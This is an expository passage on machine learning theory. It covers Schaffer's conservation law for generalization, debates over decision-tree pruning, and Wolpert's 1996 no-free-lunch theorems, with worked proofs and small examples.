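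Errors in the labels move each point in the square towards the centre, which brings few points into the region where the simple strategy wins. Errors in counting horns mix up the two kinds of snail and move each point towards the diagonal, where the simple strategy does win. Even so, the two regions became similar in size only when the chance of replacing the true horn count with a random one reached about 40 percent.

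Schaffer asked why simplification still works in practice, and suggested that analysts often include many attributes that are irrelevant, or that add little once the tree has used the others. Where an attribute clearly matters, a bias toward simpler trees can give a silly answer. If two dogs enjoy a food and a person does not, one would expect other people to dislike it. The simplification technique of Ross Quinlan, who developed the tree programs ID3 and C4.5, would predict that people like it, because three cases are too few to show a statistically significant difference between dogs and people. Schaffer considered the extrapolation from snails to large data sets only suggestive.

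### Pruning when every target is equally likely

For random targets, Schaffer gave an argument as well as experiments. As in Wolpert's maximum-entropy universe, each input's label is in effect a separate toss of a fair coin, so 1,000 noisy cases of one input can make its label almost certain but give no information about the labels of other inputs. The best prediction for any input is therefore its most common label in the training set, which is rote learning. If a group of inputs must share one prediction, the best choice is the most common label among the group's training cases.

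The unpruned tree gives each leaf the most common label among its training cases, which is the best choice for that leaf. Pruning merges leaves, which lowers expected accuracy if any leaf's prediction changes and otherwise has no effect on it. So a strategy that sometimes prunes can never do better on average than one that never prunes, and it does worse if pruning sometimes changes predictions. The argument works for any number of attributes, any size of training set and any pruning method that starts from the full tree and labels leaves by majority. It assumes that all targets are equally likely, that errors affect only the labels, and that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases.

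This result differs from the oatmeal table, where all guesses tie, because Schaffer measured i.i.d. error, which an algorithm can lower by memorizing the training set. A random sample of 50 training cases from 32 possible inputs misses about 6.5 of them on average, so roughly four in five new cases repeat an input the tree has already seen. With random targets, every tree is right half the time on the unseen inputs, so the unpruned tree's entire advantage comes from remembering the training set better.

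Wolpert (1993) replied to Schaffer with a formal analysis under almost the same title, *On Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*. He proved that Schaffer was right to dispute the inherent value of both penalizing complex functions and cross-validation, but advised caution in interpreting some of the experiments. The repeated inputs are one good reason for caution. They could lead a reader to take the experiments with random targets as evidence that large trees generalize better, when neither strategy has any advantage on the unseen inputs.

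### Theory and real data

Schaffer examined the main theorems that supporters of pruning could cite. In their 1987 paper "Occam's Razor", Blumer and colleagues had proved that an algorithm restricted to simple models can guarantee that its performance on the training data will largely carry over to new data. This makes a simple model's accuracy more predictable, but it doesn't make the model more accurate than a complex one that fits the training data better. The proof uses only the fact that there are few simple models, so it applies to any equally small collection of models, however strange. Quinlan and Ronald Rivest had proposed choosing the tree that gives the shortest description of the data, and they acknowledged that this amounts to assuming a particular prior over targets.

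Breiman and colleagues observed that error on new cases often falls as a tree grows and then slowly rises. They tried to explain this by weighing the benefit of finer divisions against the risk of mislabelling small leaves. Schaffer agreed with their mathematics but not with their informal summary of it. They had proved that the risk is bounded, but did not prove that it must outgrow the benefit. Random targets are a counterexample, because the expected error on them keeps falling as the tree divides the inputs more finely.

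The remaining evidence for pruning was that it had often worked in practice. Schaffer attributed this to researchers having tested it on problems with simple answers. For example, the best-known demonstration of the CART program was recognizing a digit from the seven segments of an electronic display. A nearly optimal tree for this problem has 10 leaves, while a full tree has 128. In *Deconstructing the Digit Recognition Problem*, Schaffer (1992) applied one respected pruning technique to variations of this problem to show that the technique's value is conditional.

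Schaffer (1992), in *Sparse Data and the Effect of Overfitting Avoidance in Decision Tree Induction*, found that whether pruning helps depends partly on the amount of training data relative to the complexity of the target. A standard program given five examples cannot grow a tree with more than five leaves. If the target needs 50, the tree is already too simple before any pruning begins, even when the labels are noisy. Schaffer demonstrated the effect first with artificial data and then with data sets from the machine learning repository at the University of California, Irvine, a standard collection for testing algorithms. On some of these real data sets, CART's pruning method lowered accuracy.

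Weiss and Indurkhya (1994), in *Decision Tree Pruning*, disputed how much this matters. They took the data sets from Schaffer's papers, added four more, and drew training samples of 200, 500 and 1,000 cases, with at least 100 trials per simulation. Unlike Schaffer, they tested every tree in the pruning sequence on separate data to find the best one, and compared it with the tree chosen by cross-validation. The unpruned tree was significantly better than the cross-validated one only for recognizing letters of the alphabet from 200 cases, where there were very few examples of each of the 26 classes. With 1,000 cases, cross-validation came close to choosing the best tree. Never pruning could be disastrous on noisy data.

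Weiss and Indurkhya concluded that with at least 200 cases, good results should generally be possible without knowing anything about the population. They called cross-validation nearly unbiased, meaning that the trees it chooses are about the right size on average, so it can still be a bias in Schaffer's sense. Their results are good evidence that the harm from pruning is usually small on data like theirs, and they thought their data sets typical of real applications. Schaffer accepted that pruning had often worked. He denied that this shows how it will do on problems of a different kind, and more runs on the same collection of data sets can't settle that.

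### The conservation law

In his 1994 paper, Schaffer moved from pruning to all learning algorithms, and from accuracy on all new cases to accuracy on unseen inputs alone. Harris (2001) restated the definitions in *Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio*. A concept learning situation is a triple (D, P, V), where D is a finite set of possible inputs, P gives the probability that each input occurs, and V lists the probability that each input's label is 1 rather than 0. If the target is not random, V contains only zeros and ones.

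An algorithm L receives n cases from this situation and returns a guess. Its generalization accuracy is the guess's accuracy on unseen inputs (1 minus its OTS error), averaged over all training samples, weighted by their probability. Generalization performance is this accuracy minus 1/2, so random guessing scores zero and an algorithm that does worse than chance scores below zero.

The law holds for every D and P, every algorithm, and every n smaller than the number of inputs that can occur. Add up the algorithm's generalization performance over all possible V, and the total is zero. Because the entries of V can take any value from 0 to 1, the sum is an integral:

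∫ (generalization accuracy of L − 1/2) dV = 0.

The proof needs only elementary probability. Let the inputs be d₁, d₂, …, and let vᵢ be the entry of V for dᵢ.

For a fixed training sample C, the probability Pr(C) is a product with one factor for each case. The factor is P(dᵢ) × vᵢ if the case has input dᵢ and label 1, and P(dᵢ) × (1 − vᵢ) if it has input dᵢ and label 0. Pr(C) therefore depends on vᵢ only for inputs in C.

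Once C is fixed, so is the guess L(C). If it assigns label 1 to an unseen input dᵢ, it is right with probability vᵢ, and if it assigns label 0, it is right with probability 1 − vᵢ. Its accuracy on unseen inputs is therefore

A(C) = Σ wᵢ × (vᵢ or 1 − vᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unseen inputs, and wᵢ is P(dᵢ) divided by the total probability of all unseen inputs. The weights wᵢ add up to 1. A(C) contains the values vᵢ only for inputs that are not in C.

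The generalization accuracy in the situation is the sum of Pr(C) × A(C) over all samples C of size n. We can integrate this sum over V one sample at a time. Since Pr(C) and A(C) have no vᵢ in common, the integral of their product is the product of their integrals. The integrals of vᵢ and 1 − vᵢ from 0 to 1 are both 1/2, so each unseen input contributes wᵢ/2 whichever label the guess assigns to it. The integral of A(C) is therefore 1/2 for every guess.

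The remaining expression is 1/2 times the sum, over all samples, of the integral of Pr(C). For any V, the sample probabilities add up to 1, so this sum is 1 and the integral of the accuracy is 1/2. Subtracting the chance level of 1/2 leaves zero.

The algorithm drops out of the proof because vᵢ and 1 − vᵢ have the same integral. This step extends the count from the oatmeal table to noisy labels and unequal input probabilities. It also depends on weighting every V equally. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) argue in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* that this weighting makes the law's total relevant only in a uniformly random universe.

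The condition on n guarantees that the sample always misses at least one input that can occur. Without it, there might be no unseen cases to score. Schaffer's experiments with random targets violate this condition because they drew 50 cases from 32 inputs, and so does the snail problem, which has three snails and two kinds. That is why one strategy could be better on average in both.

With one snail instead of three, the law applies. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, and an algorithm sees the preference of one snail and must predict the preference of a snail of the other kind. An algorithm that copies the observed preference is right with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so its generalization performance is 2(p₁ − 1/2)(p₂ − 1/2). An algorithm that reverses the observed preference has the same performance with the opposite sign. If an algorithm always predicts apple, its performance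 is (p₁ + p₂)/2 − 1/2. The table gives the performance of each algorithm at four points of the square.

| Algorithm | p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.9 | p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.1 | p₁ = 0.1, p₂ = 0.9 | p₁ = 0.1, p₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | +0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 | +0.32 |
| Reverse | −0.32 | +0.32 | +0.32 | −0.32 |
| Always apple | +0.40 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |

Each row adds up to zero, so the whole square does too. Copying is sensible if snails of different kinds tend to have similar tastes, but observing one snail cannot establish that they do.

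### What follows for practice

Schaffer summarized the law as "generalization is a zero-sum enterprise". An algorithm that beats chance in some situation must do worse than chance in another. Harris gives the corollary for two algorithms, known as "no strict improvement". For fixed D, P and n, the differences between their accuracies sum to zero over all V, so if one algorithm is more accurate for some V, it must be less accurate for another. This also applies to elaborate algorithms. A program that runs ten methods and keeps the one that cross-validates best is itself a learning algorithm, so its performance relative to chance also sums to zero.

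Schaffer (1993), in *Selecting a Classification Method by Cross-Validation*, tested the use of cross-validation to choose among classification methods. He found that it may achieve higher average performance on a set of problems than any single method, and that it reduces the risk of a very bad result. But he held that it is as much a bias as the simpler strategies, and that using it appropriately also depends on prior knowledge.

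Because the law holds for every n below the limit, extra data do not change the total either. In the coin example, doubling the flips always helps because they are all flips of the same coin that the person has to predict. The law, however, applies to predictions about inputs that have never come up, and more cases of other inputs help with these only if the inputs are related.

Schaffer had drawn the main practical lesson for researchers in his 1993 article on pruning, where he denied that the field was moving towards "methods both powerful and general". He warned against reading John Mingers's 1989 comparison of pruning methods as evidence that one method is better than another, because the ranking applies only to Mingers's test problems and to others known to resemble them. Several researchers, including Robert Holte, had found that many of the standard test data sets have very simple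 answers. Schaffer thought it would be just as wrong to infer from this that real data are usually simple, since practitioners might choose different problems in future.

Schaffer advised working out what the problems a method succeeds on have in common, so that users know when to expect it to work. Better still, designers should build that knowledge into the algorithm. If pruning works because certain targets are simple, an algorithm that explicitly uses whatever makes them simple should do better than one that benefits from it by accident.

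### Reversing the splitting rule

At the 1994 conference Schaffer illustrated the law with C4.5, Quinlan's popular decision-tree program. C4.5 chooses its questions by a criterion based on information gain, which measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the label. Schaffer said there was a "realistic" concept on which C4.5 does better with an analogous criterion based on information loss, and he challenged the audience to guess it. In February 1995 he wrote to the Machine Learning List (1995), an e-mail newsletter for researchers, that the answer was in his new paper, *Conservation of Generalization: A Case Study*. He pointed readers to Section 4.6 but did not name the concept or give any accuracies. The post is therefore evidence that he had found such a case, but not of how realistic the concept was or how large the difference was.

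A much smaller example shows how reversal might help. Suppose that bowls of oatmeal have only two attributes, hot or cold and bright or dull, and that someone has tried three of the four kinds. One program splits first on the attribute with the higher information gain, and the reversed program splits first on the other. Either way, the untried kind matches exactly one tried kind on the first attribute, so the tree predicts that kind's label.

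Now suppose the target is "tasty only if hot and bright" and the untried kind is cold and bright. Of the three tried kinds, the hot, bright one was tasty and the two dull ones were not. Brightness separates these labels perfectly, so the ordinary program tests brightness and wrongly predicts that the cold, bright bowl will be tasty. The reversed program tests heat, finds that the cold, dull bowl was bad, and correctly predicts that the cold, bright one will be bad too. The table gives the accuracy of both programs for the 16 possible targets when each of the four kinds is equally likely to be the untried one.

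| Type of target | Number of targets | Ordinary rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds have the same label | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One attribute decides the label | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One kind differs from the other three | 8 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| The label depends on whether exactly one of "hot" and "bright" holds | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all 16 | | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The ordinary rule wins by a wide margin on four targets and loses by half as much on eight. The eight include familiar rules that join two conditions with "and" or "or". In a problem this small, the result depends heavily on having only one untried kind, so the example does not predict how C4.5 behaves on larger problems. But it makes Schaffer's claim less surprising, because even a rule designed to pick the less informative question does better on some ordinary targets.

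### An early use of the law

Harris started from the "no strict improvement" corollary. He regretted that it does not show where a given algorithm has the advantage, and he set out to fill that gap for two splitting rules, information gain and gain ratio. Quinlan had introduced gain ratio, the default rule in C4.5, because information gain favours attributes with many possible values. Such an attribute divides a small training set into tiny groups, which often have uniform labels by chance. Gain ratio corrects for this by dividing the gain by a measure of how finely the attribute splits the data, and it applies only to attributes whose gain is above average.

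Harris's main example was a 1987 survey of 1,473 Indonesian women, used to predict whether a woman uses contraception. In the full data, the number of children has the highest information gain, at 0.113, compared with 0.045 for the woman's age. In a random sample of ten women, age had the highest gain, at 0.771, because its 34 possible values put nearly every woman in a group of her own. Gain ratio corrected for this and selected the woman's education, but that was not the best attribute in the full data either.

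Gain ratio also has the less familiar effect of favouring lopsided trees, with a few long branches and many short ones. Harris expected this to help when some regions of the input space benefit from a long series of questions, and to hurt when no region does. He wrote a procedure that takes a concept learning situation and a sample size and forecasts which rule will have the higher generalization accuracy, or whether they will tie. He reported that it worked well on the contraception problem.

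The procedure uses cut-offs that Harris set himself, such as a variance of 0.00044 among the attributes' information gains, so its success on other problems is uncertain. It also requires the situation as an input, including the true label probabilities in V. Someone who knew those could make the best prediction for every input without a decision tree.

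## Wolpert's 1996 theorem that no algorithm is better a priori

Schaffer's law deals with two labels and one way of adding up an algorithm's results. Wolpert proved a wider set of results that rest on the same counting argument. They all appeared in his Santa Fe Institute working paper 95-01-003, and in 1996 he published them as two papers in the journal *Neural Computation*. The first, *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, covers the ways in which all algorithms are equal, and the second covers the ways in which they differ. Schaffer's article came out two years before either, but according to Wolpert's 2020 account, it built on a preprint of the first.

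In 1992 Wolpert had examined what can be shown a priori about the link between training error and off-training-set (OTS) error. In 1996 he showed that for any two algorithms A and B there are, loosely speaking, "as many" targets for which A has the lower expected OTS error as targets for which B does. The same holds for priors over targets. The quotation marks are his, and they are needed because the count is exact for a single training set, but over all training sets of a given size the two sides are equal only if larger differences in error count for more.

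### The extended Bayesian formalism

Wolpert's 1992 formalism gave probabilities to combinations of a target, a guess and a training set. The full version, the extended Bayesian formalism, also describes the test. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, defines its parts roughly as follows:

- The target f gives the probability of each label for each input x. If the target has no randomness, one label has probability 1.
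- The training set d consists of m inputs, together written d_X, and their labels. The likelihood P(d | f) is the probability that the target f produces d.
- The guess h has the same form as f. The learning algorithm is the distribution P(h | d).
- The test input q comes from a distribution P(q | d_X), which may depend on the inputs in the training set.
- The loss compares the guessed label with the true one, and the cost C(f, h, d) is the average loss over test inputs.

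Together with a prior P(f), these pieces determine the probability of every combination of target, guess, training set and cost. Measuring an algorithm's performance requires choosing which of these four to hold fixed and which to average over, and statisticians disagree about that choice.

When the eater has tried six bowls of oatmeal and found them all bad, a Bayesian holds those six results fixed and averages over the targets that could have produced them. This gives E(C | d), the expected cost given the training set d. Conventional statisticians and most learning theorists instead hold the target fixed, say "tasty only if hot and bright", and average over all the sets of six bowls the eater might have tried. This gives E(C | f, m), the expected cost given the target f and the training set size m. Wolpert preferred the first approach because the eater knows the six results but not the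 target. But he wanted theorems that cover both, since otherwise a supporter of one school could dismiss them as answers to the other school's question.

As in 1992, Wolpert keeps P(f | d), the distribution over the true function given the data, separate from P(h | d), the distribution over the learner's guess. A Bayesian's guess follows from P(f | d), but Wolpert treats any formula linking truth and guess as an extra assumption that the mathematics does not require. His formalism extends the Bayesian one in this sense.

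Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this an idiosyncratic account of Bayesian statistics. For most Bayesians a prior expresses someone's degrees of belief, and there is no further "true" prior for it to match. Wolpert did have a true prior in mind, and suggested that someone who knew the laws of physics, the boundary conditions of the universe and the resulting laws of human psychology could in principle calculate how likely each learning problem is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to believe in such a distribution, and conventional learning theory does not need one, since it assumes only that some unknown distribution produces the inputs and labels. This doubt affects E(C | d), which cannot be calculated without a prior, but not a sum of E(C | f, m) over a list of targets, which contains no P(f).

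### The conditions

The theorem assumes off-training-set (OTS) error, so P(q | d_X) must be zero for every input in the training set. It also assumes that the guess depends on the target only through the data. This second assumption is hardly restrictive, since an algorithm with access to the target would not have to learn it. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz calls prediction methods that satisfy it non-clairvoyant in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*.

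A more substantial condition is that the likelihood is what Wolpert calls vertical, meaning that P(d | f) does not depend on the labels that f gives to inputs outside the training set. This holds if the inputs are drawn at random or taken from a fixed list. It also holds if an eater chooses each bowl based on the earlier ones, because the choice depends only on bowls already tasted.

Suppose, however, that a friend who knows all eight kinds picks six for the eater to try, and always picks bad ones before tasty ones. If one of the six is tasty, the friend must have run out of bad kinds, so both untried kinds are tasty. Six bad bowls also suggest that the untried kinds are tasty, since 37 of the 256 targets produce six bad bowls and both untried kinds are tasty in 28 of those. An algorithm that always predicts "tasty" for the untried kinds has an average error of 5/256, or about 2 percent,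 over all 256 targets. The error is this low because the friend's choice depends on the labels, and so gives information about the ones the eater has not seen.

The loss must also be homogeneous, meaning that the possible true labels give every guess the same list of losses, though perhaps in a different order. Zero-one loss is homogeneous because, with r labels, every guess has one possible loss of 0 and r − 1 possible losses of 1. Another homogeneous loss, for guessing the hour on a clock face, counts the hours between the guess and the truth, going the shorter way round. Every guess then has a loss of 0 for one true hour, each loss from 1 to 5 for two, and a loss of 6 for one. Squared error on a grade from 1 to 3 is not homogeneous, because the guess 2 has possible losses of 1, 0 and 1, while the guess 1 has 0, 1 and 4. Wolpert's second paper deals with losses that are not homogeneous.

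Schurz regards homogeneity as arguably too strong, and distinguishes a strong version of the theorem, which needs it, from a weak one. If only the average loss matters, each guess's losses across the possible outcomes need only have the same total. For example, if one guess faces losses of 0, 2 and 2 and another faces 0, 1 and 3, their averages are equal, but only the second can incur a loss of 3. Homogeneity rules out such differences by making the whole distribution of losses the same for every guess.

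The theorem still holds in most cases when the data are noisy. Training labels can contain errors as long as the likelihood stays vertical. Targets can also be random, so an average over all targets includes targets with every degree of noise. An average over deterministic functions, with a fixed amount of noise added to the test labels, needs more care. If each test label flips with a probability of 10 percent, a guess at a given input is wrong 10 percent of the time for half of the functions and 90 percent of the time for the other half, so its average error is still 1/2.

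But if the person who judges the test bowls has a cold, and calls 30 percent of the tasty ones bad without ever calling a bad one tasty, then 65 percent of the verdicts over all functions are "bad". An algorithm that always predicts "bad" errs 35 percent of the time, while one that always predicts "tasty" errs 65 percent of the time. The theorem therefore requires noise that leaves all labels equally common over all functions.

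### The four averages

Wolpert proved that all algorithms perform equally under each of four averages. For zero-one loss with r labels, their expected loss is 1 − 1/r, which is 1/2 for two labels.

- The average of E(C | f, d) over all targets f, for any training set d.
- The average of E(C | f, m) over all targets f, for any size m.
- The average of E(C | m) over all priors P(f), for any size m.
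- The average of E(C | d) over all priors P(f), for any training set d.

Every average gives equal weight to each target or each prior. The first result fixes both the target and the training set, so it holds however the training set was generated. The others require a vertical likelihood.

The two results about priors address an objection to the two about targets, which is that some targets are more likely than others, so algorithms should be compared under a prior P(f) that weights targets accordingly. Wolpert allowed any prior and averaged over all of them. If A does better than B under some priors, it must do correspondingly worse under the rest. Under the uniform prior, which is the maximum-entropy universe of his 1992 paper, all algorithms tie without any averaging over priors.

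Wolpert's results cover more than averages. When targets and guesses involve no randomness, the probability of each possible loss, summed over all targets, is the same for every algorithm. No algorithm can therefore reduce its chance of a very bad result by accepting a smaller chance of a perfect score. In the oatmeal table, for example, every guess had errors of 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and never four errors of 1/2. An algorithm that may state a probability instead of a label can make that trade. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that, when predicting a sequence day by day, more cautious forecasts produce fewer very good and very bad results but the same average.

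### A proof of the second result

The second result, for a fixed size m, is the hardest to prove. The proof here covers deterministic targets. With n inputs and r labels, there are rⁿ targets. Let λ be the average loss of a guessed label over all r possible true labels. Because the loss is homogeneous, λ is the same for every guessed label. For zero-one loss, λ is 1 − 1/r.

For a given target, the expected cost is

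E(C | f, m) = Σ P(d | f, m) × P(h | d) × C(f, h, d),

where the sum runs over all training sets d of size m and all guesses h. The factor P(h | d) does not contain f, because the guess depends on the target only through the data.

Now add up these expected costs over all targets. The order of adding does not matter, so one can hold d and h fixed and add over the targets first. The part that involves f is

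Σ P(d | f, m) × C(f, h, d).

Choosing a target means choosing its labels on the inputs in d, and then choosing its labels on the remaining u inputs. Because the likelihood is vertical, P(d | f, m) depends only on the labels of the seen inputs. Because the cost is an OTS cost, C(f, h, d) depends only on the labels of the unseen ones. The sum is therefore a product of two separate sums:

(Σ P(d | f, m) over the labels of seen inputs) × (Σ C(f, h, d) over the labels of unseen inputs).

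There are rᵘ ways to label the unseen inputs. At any unseen input q, each label occurs in rᵘ⁻¹ of these labelings, so the losses at q add up to rᵘ⁻¹ × rλ = rᵘλ, whichever label h gives q. The cost is a weighted average of the losses at the unseen inputs, so the costs over all the labelings also add up to rᵘλ.

Each labelling of the seen inputs belongs to rᵘ targets, which all have the same value of P(d | f, m). The product is therefore λ × Σ P(d | f, m), summed over all targets. This expression no longer contains h, and the probabilities P(h | d) add up to 1 for each training set, so the result does not depend on the algorithm.

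The remaining expression is λ × Σ P(d | f, m), summed over all training sets and all targets. For each target, the probabilities of the training sets add up to 1, so the total is λ × rⁿ. Dividing by the number of targets, rⁿ, gives λ.

The third result has a short proof. Under a prior P(f), the expected cost E(C | m) is the sum of P(f) × E(C | f, m) over all targets. The average of P(f) over all priors, weighted evenly, is 1/rⁿ for every target, because the set of all priors is symmetric across targets. Averaging E(C | m) over priors therefore gives the same result as averaging E(C | f, m) over targets. Wolpert writes out this step in an appendix to his 2020 account for algorithms that search for the best value of a function, and it applies unchanged to learning.

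### Mirror images

A more vivid argument works when there are only two labels. Let d be a training set, f a target, and f* the target that agrees with f on every input in d and has the opposite label on every other input. A guess that is right about f on an unseen input is wrong about f* there, and vice versa. So if the guess has OTS error e when f is the truth, it has OTS error 1 − e when f* is the truth.

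Flipping the labels a second time restores f, so the targets fall into pairs, and the errors on the two targets in each pair average 1/2. In the oatmeal example, the target in which only the reeking bowl is tasty is paired with the target in which only the odourless one is. A guess that is entirely right about one target is entirely wrong about the other, and the guess "neither is tasty" is half right about both. For a random target, f* swaps the probabilities of the two labels at each unseen input, and the errors still average 1/2. Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf give this argument in their survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), where every distribution on which a classifier does well has an "inverse" distribution on the test points.

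For each pair, if algorithm A's error on f is lower than algorithm B's by some margin, then A's error on f* is higher than B's by the same margin. So for any fixed training set, A beats B on exactly as many targets as B beats A.

The fourth result applies the same trick to priors. Every prior has a mirror prior that gives f* the probability the original gives f. Both priors make the training set d equally likely, since f and f* agree on d and the likelihood is vertical. If the algorithm's expected error given d is e under the first prior, it is 1 − e under the second. In the example of the eater with one untried bowl, the worlds (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) were such a pair, and the two algorithms' errors of 0.26 and 0.74 were swapped between them.

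With r labels instead of two, the argument uses a cycle of r targets instead of a pair. Each target in the cycle comes from the previous one by changing the label of every unseen input to the next label in a fixed order, with the first label following the last. At each unseen input, a guess is right for exactly one of the r targets, so its average error over the cycle is 1 − 1/r.

### How many is "as many"?

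The mirror target f* depends on the training set, because it flips the labels of the unseen inputs. If only the training set size m is fixed, different training sets leave different inputs unseen, and no single f* mirrors f for all of them. The two algorithms' errors summed over all targets are still equal, as in the proof, but one algorithm may win on more targets than the other.

For example, the reversed splitting rule for decision trees tied on average with the ordinary rule over 16 targets, although the ordinary rule won by 1 on four of them and lost by 1/2 on eight. Wolpert knew that the numbers of wins can differ. In the 1996 paper he wrote that there are just as many situations that favour one algorithm as the other if one weights them appropriately, and in 2020 he explained that "as many" meant weighted by performance. A reader who takes the phrase literally could wrongly conclude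 that no algorithm can beat another on most targets. An algorithm can do so if it loses by larger margins on the others.

The same is true of priors. If one draws a prior over those 16 targets uniformly from all possible priors, the reversed rule has the higher expected accuracy about 53 percent of the time and the ordinary rule about 47 percent. (The 16 probabilities are distributed like independent exponential variables divided by their sum, which reduces the calculation to a binomial one.) Averaged over all priors, the two rules still tie exactly.

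In a passage from the 1996 paper that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, Wolpert uses his results about priors to deny that uniform distributions over targets are an odd, pathological case. They and the results that go with them are, he wrote, "the average case (!)". The arithmetic supports this, but under nearly every prior in the average, an algorithm chosen without knowledge of the prior does about as well as a coin toss. With eight kinds of oatmeal, for example, there are 256 targets. If one draws a prior evenly from all priors over these targets, any fixed algorithm's expected OTS error has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of at most 0.5 / √257, or about 0.03. With 20 possible inputs, there are about a million targets, and the bound falls to 0.0005. Priors that strongly favour simple or smooth targets are a tiny part of the collection. Anyone who doubts that targets should be weighted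 equally has much the same reason to doubt that priors should be.

### Any distribution of test inputs

Sterkenburg and Grünwald state the theorem for every distribution of inputs, with the uniform average taken only over the ways of labelling them. The proof works for any such distribution because it only requires the weights of the unseen inputs to add up to 1. Suppose nine in ten of the eater's future new bowls are odourless and one in ten reeks. The guess "neither is tasty" then has the errors 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 on the four remaining targets, and these still average 1/2. The weights may also differ from one training set to the next.

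Knowing which inputs occur is not enough to predict the labels of unseen ones. Real photographs make up a minute share of all possible arrangements of pixels, but if all ways of dividing them into cats and trucks have the same weight, the photographs an algorithm has seen don't help it classify the others. An image classifier needs some link between the inputs and their labels, such as a tendency for similar photographs to have the same label.

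Jonathan Baxter (2019), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, a note that he dated August 1999, objected that the test distribution changes with the training set, because OTS error excludes the inputs the algorithm has seen. He compared this to an adversary who looks at the training set before deciding what to test. He then considered using one test distribution for all training sets. The proof requires zero weight on every input in the training set, so this single distribution would have to avoid every input that training could ever produce. That would be like training a neural network on handwritten characters and testing it on faces, which nobody should expect to work.

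Baxter was right that the exact theorem does not apply to a fixed test distribution that overlaps with the training distribution. He also held that the negative conclusion fails for very large input spaces, where repeats are possible but almost never happen, which does not follow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply the bound of Roos and colleagues to a case with 40 yes/no attributes, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million training cases. The expected i.i.d. error and the expected off-training-set (OTS) error then differ by less than about one in a million, whatever the target. Since the OTS error averages exactly 1/2 over all targets, the i.i.d. error must average within about a millionth of 1/2. Overlap can move this average away from 1/2 only to the extent that test cases repeat training cases.

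His comparison with an adversary is also not very damaging. The person who tries six kinds of oatmeal and then asks about the other two has chosen a sensible question, even though they chose it after seeing the data. Wolpert later wrote that OTS error is only a tool for separating prediction from memory, and is neither the right nor the wrong way to measure performance.

### The limits that Wolpert set

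In the introduction to the 1996 paper, Wolpert wrote that he was concerned only with "what can(not) be formally verified about the utility of various learning algorithms" by someone who makes no assumptions about targets. He insisted that he was not claiming that all algorithms are equal in practice. He thought that some algorithms tend to do better than others in the real world because the real distribution of targets is uneven. A hospital can therefore find one program more accurate than another on its own records without contradicting the theorem.

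Wolpert did not claim that all targets are equally likely. In his 2021 paper, he calls the uniform average over targets a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms, and says that reading it as a belief about the world is a category error. Someone who holds that belief must conclude that all algorithms are equally good, but this conclusion is only as sound as the belief. Wolpert calls it a secondary implication. He considers the main implication to be the trade-off, in which an advantage on some targets or priors is offset by a disadvantage on the others.

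Given these limits, Wolpert holds that people who use an algorithm have no formal justification for it until they show that the true prior is one under which it beats random guessing.

Past success does not show that one algorithm is better than another a priori. Wolpert illustrated this in 2020 with two professors, Smith and Jones, who each design algorithms to solve a series of problems. For each problem, someone records whose algorithm did better. One rule predicts that whoever has won most often will keep winning, and another predicts that the same person will start to lose. The theorem applies because the problems can serve as inputs and the winner's name as the label, so neither rule is better than the other without an assumption about the universe. This holds even if Jones picks every algorithm's next step at random.

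The theorem also does not rule out that A sometimes beats B by a wide margin while B never beats A by as much, because it compares only their separate expected errors. Wolpert took up this possibility in his second paper.

Most of the later argument was about two applications in the first paper. One is the result that cross-validation and anti-cross-validation are equal a priori, like any other two algorithms. The other is the claim that a low training error, a large training set and a small VC dimension (a measure of how many points a family of rules can label in every possible way) do not together make a low off-training-set error likely.

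Wolpert did not think the theorem explained how learning succeeds. People know little in advance about the problems they will meet, and no algorithm is better than another without such knowledge. Yet people infer very well in practice. He called this "a rather profound (if somewhat philosophical) paradox" and left it unresolved.

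## Wolpert's second 1996 paper on where algorithms do differ

The first paper's ties between algorithms hold for homogeneous losses and for averages over targets. *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996), which followed it in the same issue of *Neural Computation*, examines other comparisons. Under some of them, one algorithm has an advantage over another that does not depend on knowing which targets are likely. Wolpert later called such advantages free lunches, and in his 2021 reply to Schurz he still had to stress that the no-free-lunch theorems are consistent with many of them.

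### Squared loss favours the middle

Suppose the eater now rates each bowl of oatmeal 0, 1 or 2, and the three ratings are equally likely for an untried bowl. Squared loss is the square of the difference between the guess and the true rating, so the loss is larger when the guess is further off.

| Guess | Loss if truth is 0 | Loss if truth is 1 | Loss if truth is 2 | Average squared loss | Average zero-one loss |
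|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5/3 | 2/3 |

If every target has the same weight, the averages in the table apply to every unseen bowl, whatever the training set was. Under squared loss, an algorithm that always guesses 1 has an average OTS loss of 2/3, and one that always guesses 0 has 5/3. The two tie under zero-one loss. Squared loss also fails the weaker condition that Schurz proposed, because the three guesses have total losses of 5, 2 and 5.

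For these ratings, the average squared loss of a guess g is 2/3 + (g − 1)². The 2/3 is the variance of the ratings, which no algorithm can avoid when all targets count equally. The second term grows as g moves away from 1, the middle rating. The best algorithm under this average therefore ignores its training set and always guesses 1.

A related advantage does not need the uniform average. Suppose one algorithm guesses 0 for a bowl and another guesses 2. Tossing a coin to decide which to follow gives an expected squared loss of 2 if the truth is 0 or 2, and of 1 if the truth is 1. Guessing the mean, which is 1, gives a loss of 1 or 0 in the same cases. The mean is better by exactly 1 whatever the truth is. In general, the gain is the square of half the difference between the two guesses, so the mean beats the coin on every target for which the algorithms ever disagree about an unseen bowl.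 Zero-one loss gives no such guarantee, because if the truth is 0, the mean is always wrong while the coin is wrong only half the time.

### Randomized versions of an algorithm

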